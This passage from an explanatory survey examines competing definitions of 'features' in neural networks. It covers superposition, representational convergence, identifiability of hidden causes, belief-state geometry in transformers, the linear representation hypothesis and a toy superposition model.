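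The fragility might also come from the network more than from the pictures. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one, because properties that share neurons interfere with one another. In small artificial networks, they made networks more or less robust by changing the amount of superposition, and training for robustness reduced it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the earlier account. In the same kind of artificial network, training for robustness removed features, specifically non-robust ones, so the network had fewer to pack together. It is an open question how much of this applies to large classifiers.

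### A neuron in a sufficiently large network

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with the third definition in mind. A property counts as a feature if there is some size beyond which networks reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They compare this to the "epsilon-delta" definitions of calculus, and it has a similar logical form:

$$p \text{ is a feature} \iff \text{there is a size } N \text{ such that networks larger than } N \text{ have a neuron for } p.$$

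Curves qualify as features because researchers find curve detectors in many vision models above some minimal size. The definition does not depend on what people understand, so it could include any chemical structure that AlphaFold represents but people do not know about. It also excludes "cat + car" if large networks dedicate neurons to cats and to cars but not to the mixture.

Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is least helpful for properties in superposition, the case where they most need it. Even arbitrarily large networks may store a large fraction of their properties in superposition, with no neuron of their own. If some properties matter more than others, any given property should still eventually get its own neuron in a large enough network. But researchers cannot build that network, so they cannot check whether a property they have only seen in superposition meets the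 definition.

The definition's proposers call it slightly circular. To apply it, one must already know when a neuron is "for" being a dog rather than for something that goes with it, such as a wet nose. One would have to start with a list of candidate properties, which a definition of "feature" was supposed to provide. Also, in layers where one can freely mix and unmix the neurons, a dedicated neuron for dogs would be an accident.

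Using the word "reliably" also assumes that large networks represent the same properties, which might not be true. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they share a design. A fragile pattern could therefore satisfy the definition if "networks" meant classifiers trained with labels, but fail it if the word covered networks trained in any way.

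### How far networks agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a red ball and the caption "a red ball" both come from the same scene, so a vision model and a language model that each learn enough about what produces their data should come to represent it in similar ways. One reason to expect this is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

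Two networks have different neurons, so one can't compare their activations number by number. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each picture, they find the $k$ other pictures whose activations are most similar in the first network, do the same in the second network, and calculate what fraction of the neighbours the two lists share. If $k$ is 10 and the lists have three pictures in common, the score for that picture is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all pictures. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model the captions.

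Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker models were. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models, although they were not trained on images. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sources may carry different information, which would limit this similarity. For example, touch conveys the shape of a ball but not its colour.

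Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size can inflate such scores, partly because of width, the number of neurons in a layer. With many neurons and a limited number of inputs, two unrelated sets of activations will look somewhat similar by chance. For a widely used global measure, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, the chance score grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of neurons and $n$ the number of inputs, so wider models appear to agree more. Width affects neighbour overlap much less, because the chance score for $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ however wide the layer is. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, that is 1%.

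The other problem is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They recalculated the score for many different shuffles, repeating the search for the best layers each time, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling normally produces. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the global measures. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant, but the models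 agreed only on which inputs were neighbours, not on how far away they were.

Huh and colleagues mainly measured neighbour overlap, so their finding holds only in a weaker form than the hypothesis they drew from it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ranking kinds of agreement by strength. The hypothesis claims the strongest kind, while neighbour overlap is evidence for one of the weakest. Agreement of any strength also leaves open what the shared states represent, as Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

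*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a closer match by comparing how internal states affect the output. For each word, the study finds the vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word when added to a layer's activation. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words not used in the fitting. The researchers took a word's vector from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model then named a different object in that region. This is stronger evidence than neighbour overlap, though the second model had also learned from text, which may explain some of the match.

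Even a perfect match up to rotation would not give the third definition what it needs. Suppose that one network has a neuron for red and a neuron for round. Rotating its activations by 45 degrees produces a second network with the neurons

$$\frac{\text{red} + \text{round}}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{round} - \text{red}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The distances between inputs are the same in both networks, so each input has the same neighbours, and the two networks would get a perfect score on the measures described above. Yet the second network has no neuron for red. Its neurons are mixtures of the "cat + car" kind that the definition was supposed to exclude.

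The definition needs evidence about individual neurons, and there is less of that. Olah's group found curve detectors in four image classifiers. Huh and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. These results support the definition for some visual properties, but they don't show that different networks represent mostly the same things.

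### Functions of the input and the five requirements

A function can count as useful even when it mixes a useful feature with an irrelevant one. If $f$ has usefulness $\rho$ and $g$ is unrelated to both $f$ and the label, their scaled sum, $(f + g)/\sqrt{2}$, has usefulness $\rho/\sqrt{2}$, or about 70% of the original. If $f$ is robust but small changes to the input disturb $g$ enough, the sum counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although its only useful part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh with this observation. They reply that such mixtures can't explain their results, because the relabelling would have attached the useful part to the wrong class. Their experiment therefore supports a narrower notion of a non-robust feature than the one they defined.

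None of the definitions requires the network under study to contain a vehicle for the feature. Ilyas and colleagues come closest to requiring one. They identify the features a classifier has learned with the activations in its second-to-last layer, because the classifier calculates its answer from a weighted sum of those activations. The third definition requires a neuron, but in some larger network. A larger version of Hinton's family-tree network might well dedicate a unit to the sex of person 1. Sex would then be a feature, but we still would not know whether the network Hinton trained represents it.

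The definitions don't require the network to use the feature either. A function can correlate with the label without influencing a given network's answer. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, suggest thinking of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for future computations, and they note that some features may concern intermediate steps or the output. In an animal, "reach arm" would be an example. Any internal state that is completely determined by the input can be described as a function of the input, but a list of the inputs that lead to "reach arm" would be a poor guide to what that state does.

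The definition of usefulness compares every feature with the label that the experimenter chose, whatever the feature is about. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is negative whenever the feature disagrees with that label, which can happen even when the feature is not in error. Suppose $f$ measures the length of the snout, and a cat has an unusually long one. The product is negative because a long snout suggests a dog, but $f$ has measured the snout correctly.

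Functions of the input are most limited in capturing content. A dog and a stuffed toy can produce the same pixels, so whether a picture shows a dog is not a function of the input. At best, a function can give the probability that a dog produced those pixels. This probability depends on how many dogs and stuffed toys people photograph, and the pixels of one picture don't contain that information.

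## Features as the hidden causes of the data

Whether a picture shows a dog is not a function of its pixels, but the dog is usually one of the causes of those pixels. Researchers in *causal representation learning* build on this. They assume that a list of hidden causes $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, such as the kind of animal, its size and the strength of the light, produces the picture $x$ through some process $g$:

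$$x = g(z).$$

Under this proposal, a network has a feature when some part of its state recovers one component of $z$. If $z_1$ is the size of the dog, the neuron or direction that recovers $z_1$ is the vehicle, and the size of the dog is the content. The definition therefore refers directly to distal properties, unlike the definitions based on functions of the input.

Much of the early work on this idea was called *disentanglement*. As Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the term has no accepted formal definition either, but the common idea is that changing one hidden cause should change one number in the representation. Researchers don't expect a network to store the causes in a particular order or in particular units, so they usually aim to recover them up to reordering and rescaling,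 as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The causes are *identifiable* in this sense if all accounts that fit the evidence agree about them, except in order and scale.

### Two accounts of the same pictures

Suppose that pictures of dogs have only two hidden causes, the dog's size $z_1$ and the brightness of the light $z_2$. They are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone else claims that the real causes are

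$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which one gets by rotating the axes by 45 degrees. A large dog in bright light, with $z = (1, 1)$, has $w = (1.41, 0)$ on this account.

The probability density of $z$ is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation does not change that distance, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. The second person can then propose a process that undoes the rotation and applies $g$ to the result. It produces the same pictures equally often, so no collection of pictures, however large, can favour one account over the other. Other angles work just as well, so there are infinitely many rival accounts. This is the problem of "cat + car" again, except that the mixtures are now in the supposed causes rather than in functions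 of the picture.

This example works because the values follow a bell curve. If size and brightness were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the possible values of $z$ would fill a square, and the rotation would turn it into a diamond. At the tip of the diamond, where $w_1$ is largest, $w_2$ has to be 0, so the two are no longer independent. *Independent component analysis*, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, can use this dependence to find the causes if $g$ is linear and the causes are independent and not Gaussian.

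The clue is not enough if $g$ can be nonlinear. One can stretch each evenly spread cause until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and compress each result back to an even spread. The new causes are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist in general. Suppose that $z$ has at least two components and that they are independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

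$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The second condition means that changing any one of the old causes changes all of the new ones. Therefore, if a network's representation is disentangled with respect to $z$, it is completely entangled with respect to $f(z)$, even though both sets of causes produce the same data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help tell them apart.

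The theorem covers only independent causes, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also allows any process $g$, while the processes that produce real pictures may have a structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice, but conclude that it requires an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data.

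### An experiment with 12,000 networks

Researchers had claimed that several methods have a suitable preference. Locatello and colleagues tested six of these methods, all based on a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and then reconstructs the picture from them. Each method adds its own penalty, usually one that pushes the ten numbers towards statistical independence. The team trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on seven collections of pictures, some of which showed simple shapes. This produced 12,600 networks. The team knew the hidden causes of all the pictures, so they could measure how well each network had separated those causes.

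On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. Runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good settings because of luckier starting points.

Someone who doesn't know the causes would need another way to recognise the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues tried several quantities that can be calculated without labels, such as the reconstruction error, but none reliably identified the well-disentangled networks. They also tried reusing the setting that had scored best in an earlier test. When the collection and the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, this did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. That fell to 59.3% with a different collection, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too, which is little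 better than a coin toss.

The experiments used small networks and artificial pictures, and none of the six methods resembles the training of a modern language model. Still, the methods were designed to separate hidden causes, and they did so unreliably. Ordinary training isn't designed to separate them, so it would be rash to assume that it does.

### Evidence that separates the accounts

One way to choose between the two accounts of the dog pictures is to get another kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues list interventions, natural variation between situations, and assumptions built into the method. In the example, someone might turn up the lamp and photograph the same dog again, or compare indoor pictures with outdoor ones, where brightness varies twice as much.

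| Extra evidence | With size and brightness as causes | With the rotated causes |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness rises by 1 between two pictures | The causes change by (0, 1) | The causes change by (0.71, 0.71) |
| Outdoors, the standard deviation of brightness is 2 | The causes are still independent | The causes have a covariance of 1.5 |

The outdoor pictures count against the rotated causes because those causes would have to become correlated for no apparent reason. This argument requires side information about which pictures were taken outdoors, because nobody could compare the two situations if the pictures were mixed together without labels.

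The pair of pictures does not settle the question, because turning up the lamp can also be described as changing both of the rotated causes. Ruling out that description requires assuming that most changes in the world affect only a few causes at a time. Given many pairs, one can then prefer the description in which the fewest causes change per pair. That will be size and brightness if people sometimes swap the dog and sometimes adjust the lamp, but rarely do both.

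Joshi and colleagues apply this assumption to language models with a method called the *sparse shift autoencoder*. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to reordering and rescaling. But if sentiment always changes along with topic, the method can't separate the two. An ordinary *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has no such guarantee. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and other dictionaries may fit the activations equally well.

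### What predicting the next token recovers

Language models don't learn from carefully chosen pairs. They learn to predict the next token, and Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether this is enough to recover the hidden causes of text. In their model, the causes are concepts with a limited number of values, such as a topic that is sport, politics or technology. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. A combination of values, $c$, produces both the preceding text $x$ and the next token $y$, and $x$ tells us nothing more about $y$ once we know $c$. Liu and colleagues prove that if a network predicts perfectly, its final activation is approximately

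$$f(x) \approx A \begin{pmatrix} \log p(c_1 \mid x) \\ \vdots \\ \log p(c_\ell \mid x) \end{pmatrix} + b,$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_\ell$ are all the possible combinations of values, and the matrix $A$ and the list $b$ are the same for every text. So the activation is a weighted mixture of the logarithms of the probabilities that an ideal reader would give to each combination.

The theorem needs several assumptions besides perfect prediction. There must be a set of tokens whose output weights differ in as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, which is probably true of real models. The text and the next token together must almost completely determine the values of the concepts. Switching from one token in the set to another must also barely change the probabilities of those values, with or without the text. Liu and colleagues defend this last assumption by pointing out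 that one token usually involves few concepts, while one concept can lead to many tokens. But the matrix $A$ is built from the same differences between tokens that the assumption requires to be tiny, so the assumption that keeps the error small also tends to weaken the part of the activation that carries the concepts.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that the network represents each concept separately. With 20 yes-or-no concepts there are $2^{20}$ combinations, over a million, and $A$ maps their log-probabilities to perhaps a few thousand numbers. The theorem holds only up to a linear mixture, so it can't rule out the 45-degree rotation, which is one such mixture. Liu and colleagues leave unmixing the activation to future work.

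They tested a consequence of the theorem on existing language models. If two texts differ in a single concept, the difference between their activations should point in a direction specific to that concept, and a probe for the concept should have weights in a similar direction. Using pairs of texts for 27 yes-or-no concepts, they found that the difference for each concept matched the weights of that concept's probe and mostly did not match the weights of the others. This is rather weak support, because they trained the probes on the same pairs, so some agreement was to be expected, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

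### Beliefs about hidden states

It makes sense that this theorem concerns probabilities, since $g$ has no inverse when a dog and a stuffed toy can produce the same picture. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such probabilities in transformers, the type of network behind current language models (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). They trained small transformers on sequences from processes they had written, so they knew the hidden states and could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about them.

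One of their illustrations is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer knows the rule but not where in the cycle the sequence began:

| Digits seen so far | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is "random" | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
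| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three probabilities for the hidden states make up the observer's *belief state*. Each new digit $x$ changes the belief state $\eta$ according to Bayes' rule,

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting $x$. The denominator is the sum of the numbers above it, so the new probabilities add up to 1. Because they do, one can draw every belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one hidden state.

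For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal in the triangle. After training a transformer on sequences from the process, they fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the ideal belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent everything to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply a result of fitting high-dimensional activations to the expected shape.

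In that process, belief states that are close together also give similar predictions for the next token, so the network might have represented only its next prediction. Different belief states can give the same prediction, however, as the first and third rows of the table show with their equal chances of a 1. Shai and colleagues tested this possibility with another process, which emits two random digits and then a third that depends on both. Distances between the network's states followed distances between the ideal belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions much less ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, the researchers found the whole figure only when they combined the activations of all layers.

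The network thus carries information about a hidden cause, but in an unusual form for a feature. In the main experiment, one plane represents all three probabilities, and the network has no separate yes-or-no detector for each hidden state. Shai and colleagues expect the relation between belief states and features to be complicated, since one belief state might involve several features and one feature might appear in several belief states.

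If the process has several independent parts, the network separates them to some degree. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the training data showed that there were five. Representing beliefs about every joint combination of states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while representing each process separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, and each process had its own plane, roughly perpendicular to the others. Larger networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

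The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the ideal beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The networks still began by using about ten dimensions, although this made their predictions worse, and used more only later in training. This looks like the kind of built-in preference that the impossibility theorem makes necessary. But it favours separating the processes from one another, and doesn't give each hidden state its own direction. The researchers also needed to know the five processes to find the planes.

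None of this shows that the network uses the beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm a transformer could use to update them. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues changed the beliefs directly. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and found the beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the activation. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the altered beliefs would predict, and partial replacements had intermediate effects. The intervention didn't work for every process they tried.

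Belief states are much harder to find in a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden process. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Google's model Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE units whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar figure with more corners. If the position in the figure represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single unit in the group. Of 13 candidate groups, 5 passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, compared with none of 3 control groups made from random units. One of the five seems to concern whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Steering the model towards this group's corners scored 0.419, the highest of any group, but a control group reached 0.358, and the corner for the second person was hard to recognise even in unaltered text.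 Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### Whether the world has one list of causes

In the experiments with artificial data, there is a true $z$ because somebody wrote it into a program. But the data don't determine it, since infinitely many hidden processes produce the same sequences, as Shai and colleagues point out. They expect a network to represent beliefs about the smallest of these processes, which one can define entirely by the probabilities it gives to future tokens. We can therefore describe a belief state either as information about the hidden state of a process (a distal description) or as a prediction of all the tokens to come (a proximal one). The two always coincide in these experiments, so the fractal doesn't establish that the network represents anything beyond the signal.

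Ehrlich and colleagues prove something similar about their agents. Any process that produces two streams of tokens can be described as two agents responding to each other, even if it didn't arise that way. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence that there are two agents. At most, the two-agent description may be more economical than the alternatives.

The problem is harder in the natural world, where causes come at many levels of detail. The colour of a ball is a cause of its picture, and it can be fully described either by the amounts of red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness. Changing only the hue usually changes several of the three amounts, and changing only the amount of red usually changes the hue and the brightness. Intervening can't settle which list contains the real causes, because what counts as changing a single cause depends on which controls one has.

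Joshi and colleagues accept this and give up on a privileged list. They suggest treating $z$ as a way to specify which distinctions matter to the researcher, such as those that remain independent or those that respond to an intervention. What the researcher can identify then depends on how they can interact with the system. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. This seems right about the evidence, but it weakens the proposal as a definition, because which features a network has now depends partly on a choice made by whoever is asking. The proposal is still less arbitrary than requiring that people understand the property, because once someone has chosen the interactions, the mathematics determines what they can identify.

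That choice also determines how well the proposal meets the requirement not to count everything as a feature. If size and brightness are the agreed causes, and there is enough evidence to identify them, the proposal excludes the rotated pair. But the causes of a photograph also include the shutter speed, the dog's last meal and the photographer's reasons for being there. Unless someone limits the list, any of these is a candidate feature, and so is any combination of them that still determines the picture.

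Belief states help make sense of error, which the bare definition does not. If a feature must recover its cause exactly, a detector that fires at a stuffed toy doesn't count as a dog detector, so it can't be a mistaken one. Comparing a network with an ideal observer separates two kinds of error. After seeing a single 1, the ideal observer in the table gives probability 2/3 to the next step being the random one. If the next step is actually the 0 step, that belief is misleading but justified. A network that gave the random step a probability of 0.95 after the same 1 would be making a real mistake about the evidence. Telling these errors apart requires first deciding that the state is about the steps of the cycle, and a theory of content has to justify that decision.

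The proposal is least specific about the network itself. It requires a part of the state from which the cause can be recovered, but Liu and colleagues' theorem shows only that the cause can be recovered from the activation as a whole, and the 2026 experiments by Shai and colleagues found a plane for each process. The proposal also doesn't require the network to use what it has recovered. Ehrlich and colleagues had to test for use separately, and they could predict the effect of their interventions so precisely because they had written the hidden process themselves.

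## Features as directions, subspaces and curves in activation space

Even if we can recover a dog's size from some part of a network's state, we still don't know what form that part takes. Several proposals address this by describing a feature as a line, plane or curve in activation space on which the network stores a property. Most of them grew out of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent properties as directions.

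### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The idea owes much to word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for words. Elhage and colleagues recount how researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and ended up near "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and we can naturally call this shared step a gender direction.

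Elhage and colleagues extend the idea to any layer. If several properties are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on, the activation in a linear representation is

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for property $i$. The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the step from the strengths to the activation has to be linear. One reason to expect this format is that a neuron begins by computing a weighted sum, so the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. It would need more steps to recover a property stored in a more complicated way.

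They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on which features one chooses. Suppose a layer stores the time of day as the position of the hand on a 24-hour clock, using one number for how far the hand points to the right and another for how far it points up. No single direction tracks the hour, because the hand ends the day where it began, but one direction tracks the hand's horizontal position and another tracks its vertical position. The representation is therefore nonlinear if the feature is the hour, but linear if the features are the two positions. One could even declare every neuron's activation a feature, which would make every layer of every network linear, so the hypothesis is only as definite as the list of features it is applied to.

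It also matters how many of those properties have directions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features that networks use are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. According to the post, the weak form is well supported and the strong form is much more speculative. Finding many directions is poor evidence that there is nothing else, especially if researchers mostly use methods that can only find directions. This matters in practice because some researchers have proposed listing all the features in a model and checking whether each is safe, which would miss anything the model represents in another format or knows without representing it explicitly.

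The weak form can't define a feature, since it allows features that are not directions. The strong form comes closer, but it only limits what a feature can be. The input layer of Hinton's family-tree network had a direction for every possible set of people, so a definition must also specify which directions are features.

### Directions from pairs of words

One way to specify feature directions is to start from pairs of words that differ in a single respect. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people mean at least three things when they call a concept linear. They may mean that pairs like king and queen all differ in the same direction, that a linear probe can detect the concept, or that adding a vector changes only that concept. Park and colleagues define the first precisely and prove that it is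 connected to the other two.

A language model turns a text $x$ into a final activation $\lambda(x)$. It also has a list of output weights $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and it gives the next word the probability

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

Park and colleagues treat a concept, such as male or female, as a hidden variable that the text influences and that in turn influences the next word. Changing only this variable turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". A direction $\bar\gamma$ represents the concept if every such pair differs by a positive multiple of it:

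$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\, \bar\gamma, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The number $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair, but the direction may not.

The connection to probes takes one line. If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, and

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma.$$

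The weighted sum $\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$ measures how strongly the model favours the female word of any pair. A trained probe might also pick up accidental correlations, for example if the French texts in its training set were mostly about men. The direction from word pairs avoids this. For interventions, Park and colleagues define a second vector. Adding it to $\lambda(x)$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the word begins with a capital letter.

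Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in a version of Meta's Llama 2. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words' vectors over all pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs matched the average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and at the largest strength "king" was no longer among the top five.

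This defines precisely what it means for a concept to have a direction, but only for a concept chosen in advance. To write down the pairs, someone must already know that kings and queens differ in sex and must decide to ignore any other difference between the words. We can then use the definition to test whether the model has a direction for that concept, but not to list the concepts the model has.

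Park and colleagues also assume that the output word determines the concept's value. The direction therefore concerns which word comes next, a proximal property. It would look the same whether a model leaned towards "queen" because it represents the monarch as a woman or because "queen" is common after such phrases. The definition also covers only the final activation and the output weights, while most research on features concerns intermediate layers.

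### Which facts about geometry matter

Researchers often compare the angles between directions, but Park and colleagues show that training doesn't determine these angles. Multiplying all the output weights by an invertible matrix $A$ and the final activations by $A^{-\top}$ leaves the model's predictions exactly the same. This transformation keeps parallel differences parallel but usually changes the angle between perpendicular directions.

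They therefore choose a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular, and they estimate it from the spread of the output weights of all words. Most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular by this measure. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It represents categories as polytopes, which generalize triangles and pyramids to any number of dimensions, and tests this on more than 900 concepts.

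However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions and the polytopes appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This is not so surprising for the perpendicular directions, since unrelated directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Park and colleagues' Llama 2 model typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. A right angle alone therefore doesn't show that a model represents two concepts separately.

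*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If representations count as the same after stretching and shearing, it is meaningful to claim that two word pairs have parallel differences, but not that two concepts are perpendicular. If they count as the same only after rotation, claims about angles are also meaningful. If they count as the same only after reordering the neurons, claims about single neurons are meaningful too. Claims about parallel differences are among the safest of these. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them.

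### Five properties in two dimensions

A layer with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs to represent far more properties than that. Superposition would solve the problem by letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn to do this by training a very small one to compress a list of numbers and then recover it:

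$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The list $x$ contains the strengths of $n$ properties. Each strength is 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ maps $x$ to a shorter list, $h$, and its $i$-th column is the direction for property $i$. The network then computes $x'$, its estimate of $x$, by taking a weighted sum of $h$ along each direction, adding a constant from the list $b$, and replacing negative results with 0 (ReLU). Training reduces the difference between $x'$ and $x$, counting errors on important properties more heavily.

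Without the ReLU, such a network never benefits from representing more properties than $h$ has dimensions. With it, the number of properties the network represents depends on how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five properties and two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

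In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. So if only one property is present, reading its neighbour gives 0.31 instead of 0. The table shows the weighted sums before the constant and the ReLU, for directions of length 1 and properties at full strength.

| Reading along the direction for | Only property 1 present | Properties 1 and 2 present | Properties 1 and 3 present |
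|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 (0°) | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Property 2 (72°) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Property 3 (144°) | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Property 4 (216°) | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Property 5 (288°) | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If only property 1 is present, the network can remove the incorrect readings. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a negative constant removes the two readings of 0.31. The constant also lowers the correct reading, and Elhage and colleagues found that the network makes its directions longer to compensate. No constant can correct the last column, because the strongest reading there belongs to property 2, which is absent, and the readings for the two properties that are present are close to zero.

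The network can tolerate this only if it is rare. When each property is absent from 90% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more of the five occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each were absent from half of inputs, the figure would be 81%.

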